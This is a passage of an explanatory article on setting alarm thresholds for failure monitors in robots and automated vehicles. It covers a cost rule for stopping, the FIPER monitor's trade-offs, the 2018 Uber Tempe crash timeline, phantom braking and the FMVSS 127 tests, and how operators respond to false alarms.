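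If one more second would show for certain whether the robot will fail, and an alarm could then still avert 60% of the loss, waiting would be better than stopping now or carrying on. The robot would stop only in the 10% of cases where it was failing, at an expected cost of 0.1 × (5 + 40) = 4.5. Waiting would still be best as long as the later alarm could avert more than 25% of the loss. If a mug is slipping out of the gripper, though, an alarm a second later may come too late to do that.

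C/(eL) is therefore the lowest probability at which an alarm can be worthwhile, and the best threshold may be higher. Finding the best threshold is an optimal stopping problem. Engineers would have to model how the forecast and e change during a rollout, then work backwards from the end.

The rule also requires a true probability, and most failure scores aren't probabilities. Engineers can convert scores into probabilities by counting how often rollouts with a given score fail, but this takes a lot of data when the threshold is low. To be 95% confident that a given score means a failure probability below 0.14%, they would need about 2,100 rollouts with that score, none of which failed.

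Failures can also be hard to price. An injury and a few lost minutes have no natural common unit, and a company may want to avoid one very large loss even if many small stops cost more on average.

### When failures are rare

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, 1,000 rollouts would have 40 failures and 960 successes. FIPER is the monitor that requires both novelty and uncertain actions to raise an alarm. The table shows how two of its settings would perform on these rollouts if they did as well as in FIPER's own tests.

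| Setting | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 91% | 65% | 36 | 336 | 10% |
| Strict | 59% | 87% | 24 | 125 | 16% |

This is only an illustration, because it applies figures from one set of robots to another. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER only on policies trained for a single task, often under altered conditions. At the sensitive setting, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 3.8% for most alarms to be true.

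The cost rule shows when each setting is worth using. The next table gives the total cost of 1,000 rollouts if a stop costs 5 and an alarm prevents 70% of the loss. "Always stop" means a person intervenes in every rollout.

| Cost of one failure | No monitor | Strict | Sensitive | Always stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **400** | 977 | 2,007 | 5,120 |
| 100 | 4,000 | **3,090** | 3,314 | 6,200 |
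| 500 | 20,000 | 12,482 | **9,122** | 11,000 |
| 5,000 | 200,000 | 118,142 | 74,462 | **65,000** |

The cheapest option depends on how much a failure costs. The strict setting becomes worthwhile when a failure costs more than about 45, and the sensitive setting becomes cheaper than the strict one at 125. Above about 1,245, having a person step in every time is cheaper than either setting. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of the sensitive setting, because its alarms came earlier in FIPER's tests and would probably prevent more of each loss.

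A monitor that suits a robot during development may therefore be a poor choice once the robot improves. If the failure rate fell from 4% to 0.4%, the sensitive setting would catch about four failures in 1,000 rollouts and raise about 349 false alarms.

### One second of delay in an Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US safety board's report on the crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline from the car's records.

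| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle, not in the car's path | no response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object, not moving | no response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | no response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle, not in the car's path | no response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object, partly in the car's path | system planned to steer around it |
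| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle, fully in the car's path | system began to hold back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle, fully in the car's path | system sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | — | operator took the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked only after the impact.

Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, above 7 m/s², or a very sudden change in braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard or find another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

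Unnecessary hard braking is risky because a car behind may not stop in time. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the system braked hard only when this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In terms of the cost rule, the design treated e as zero whenever a collision was unavoidable, although a slower impact usually does less harm.

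The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have taken a steady deceleration of 8.4 m/s², which was above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but within the car's ability on that road. Braking immediately at Uber's limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have made a fairly small difference to the impact speed.

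The system also didn't alert the operator when the delay began, but only 0.2 seconds before impact. A needless sound does far less harm than needless hard braking, so under the cost rule the alert should have had a much lower threshold. Even an alert at the start of the delay might have come too late, though, because the same operator had taken three seconds to take over after an alert earlier in the trip.

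Better tracking would have helped much more than a different threshold. Every time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't infer that she was crossing the road. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

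The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

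The NTSB named the operator's use of a personal phone, which distracted her, as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. But it found that combining the delay with not braking for unavoidable crashes had reduced safety.

Uber later removed the delay and let the system brake hard to soften a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. At lower speeds, a car can wait longer before it has to brake, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

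### Automatic braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking, now standard on almost all new cars in the United States, faces the same trade-off. It brakes when the car detects an imminent collision. If it brakes too late, the car hits something, and if it brakes for a shadow or a metal plate, which drivers call phantom braking, the car behind may hit the braking car.

In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering 695,000 Tesla cars after receiving 300 reports of unexpected braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the number of reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026. It noted that Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and judged the danger to be low because the cars stayed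 in their lanes and the gap to the car behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision.

These figures are counts of reports, not a false-alarm rate. Many drivers never report incidents, and some may stop reporting once they get used to them. The figures also don't show whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real hazards.

*Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) describes a legal complaint by eleven drivers who say their cars stopped suddenly without warning, in one case at 100 km/h on a motorway. The French transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

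A 2024 US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes tests for both missed and false braking. It requires a car to warn the driver and then brake in time to avoid touching the obstacle. In the tests, the car must stop by itself behind a stationary car from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. It must also avoid an adult dummy in daylight and in darkness, and a child dummy that moves out from behind parked cars.

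A car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 80 km/h, so it must start braking at least 1.2 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. At that point, an attentive driver might still be planning to steer around the stationary car.

The rule has two tests for false braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 2.5 m/s².

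These tests can detect a car that always brakes for steel plates, but they are too short to measure how often a car brakes for no reason. The car makes two approaches, each with and without the driver braking. Each of these four runs covers about 111 m, so completing all four once takes less than half a kilometre. A car that braked at random once every 1,000 km would almost certainly pass.

The rule also bars manufacturers from letting most drivers turn the system off, with exceptions such as police cars and towing. This prevents annoyed drivers from disabling a useful system, but they also can't turn off one that gives too many false alarms.

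Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that lawsuits and a regulatory freeze have left carmakers unsure when the rule will take effect and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

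NHTSA's main reason for the delay is missed braking. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. But NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts all road users at greater risk.

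### How people respond to false alarms

When an alarm calls a person instead of stopping the robot, e also depends on whether that person responds. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a main task and interrupted it with alarms that were only sometimes true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly half the alarms if half were true. Most of the others answered all the alarms or none.

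This could cancel the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. In the factory illustration, 10% of alarms were true at the sensitive setting and 16% at the strict one. If an operator answered those same percentages of alarms without being able to tell which were true, they would respond to about four real failures in 1,000 rollouts at either setting, even though the sensitive monitor would catch 12 more.

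False alarms can also do more harm than an equal number of misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system faults. An aid prone to false alarms reduced their overall performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms made them less willing to act on an alarm and to trust the aid when it was silent.

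Experienced operators who can check an alarm themselves may respond differently. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings from actual air traffic control that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings overall, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded. Someone supervising several robots from another room would have less information and might behave more like the students.

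A monitor that rarely raises an alarm can cause a different problem, because people stop paying attention to a system that almost always works. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator in the crash had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. On the final trip, the operator was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.
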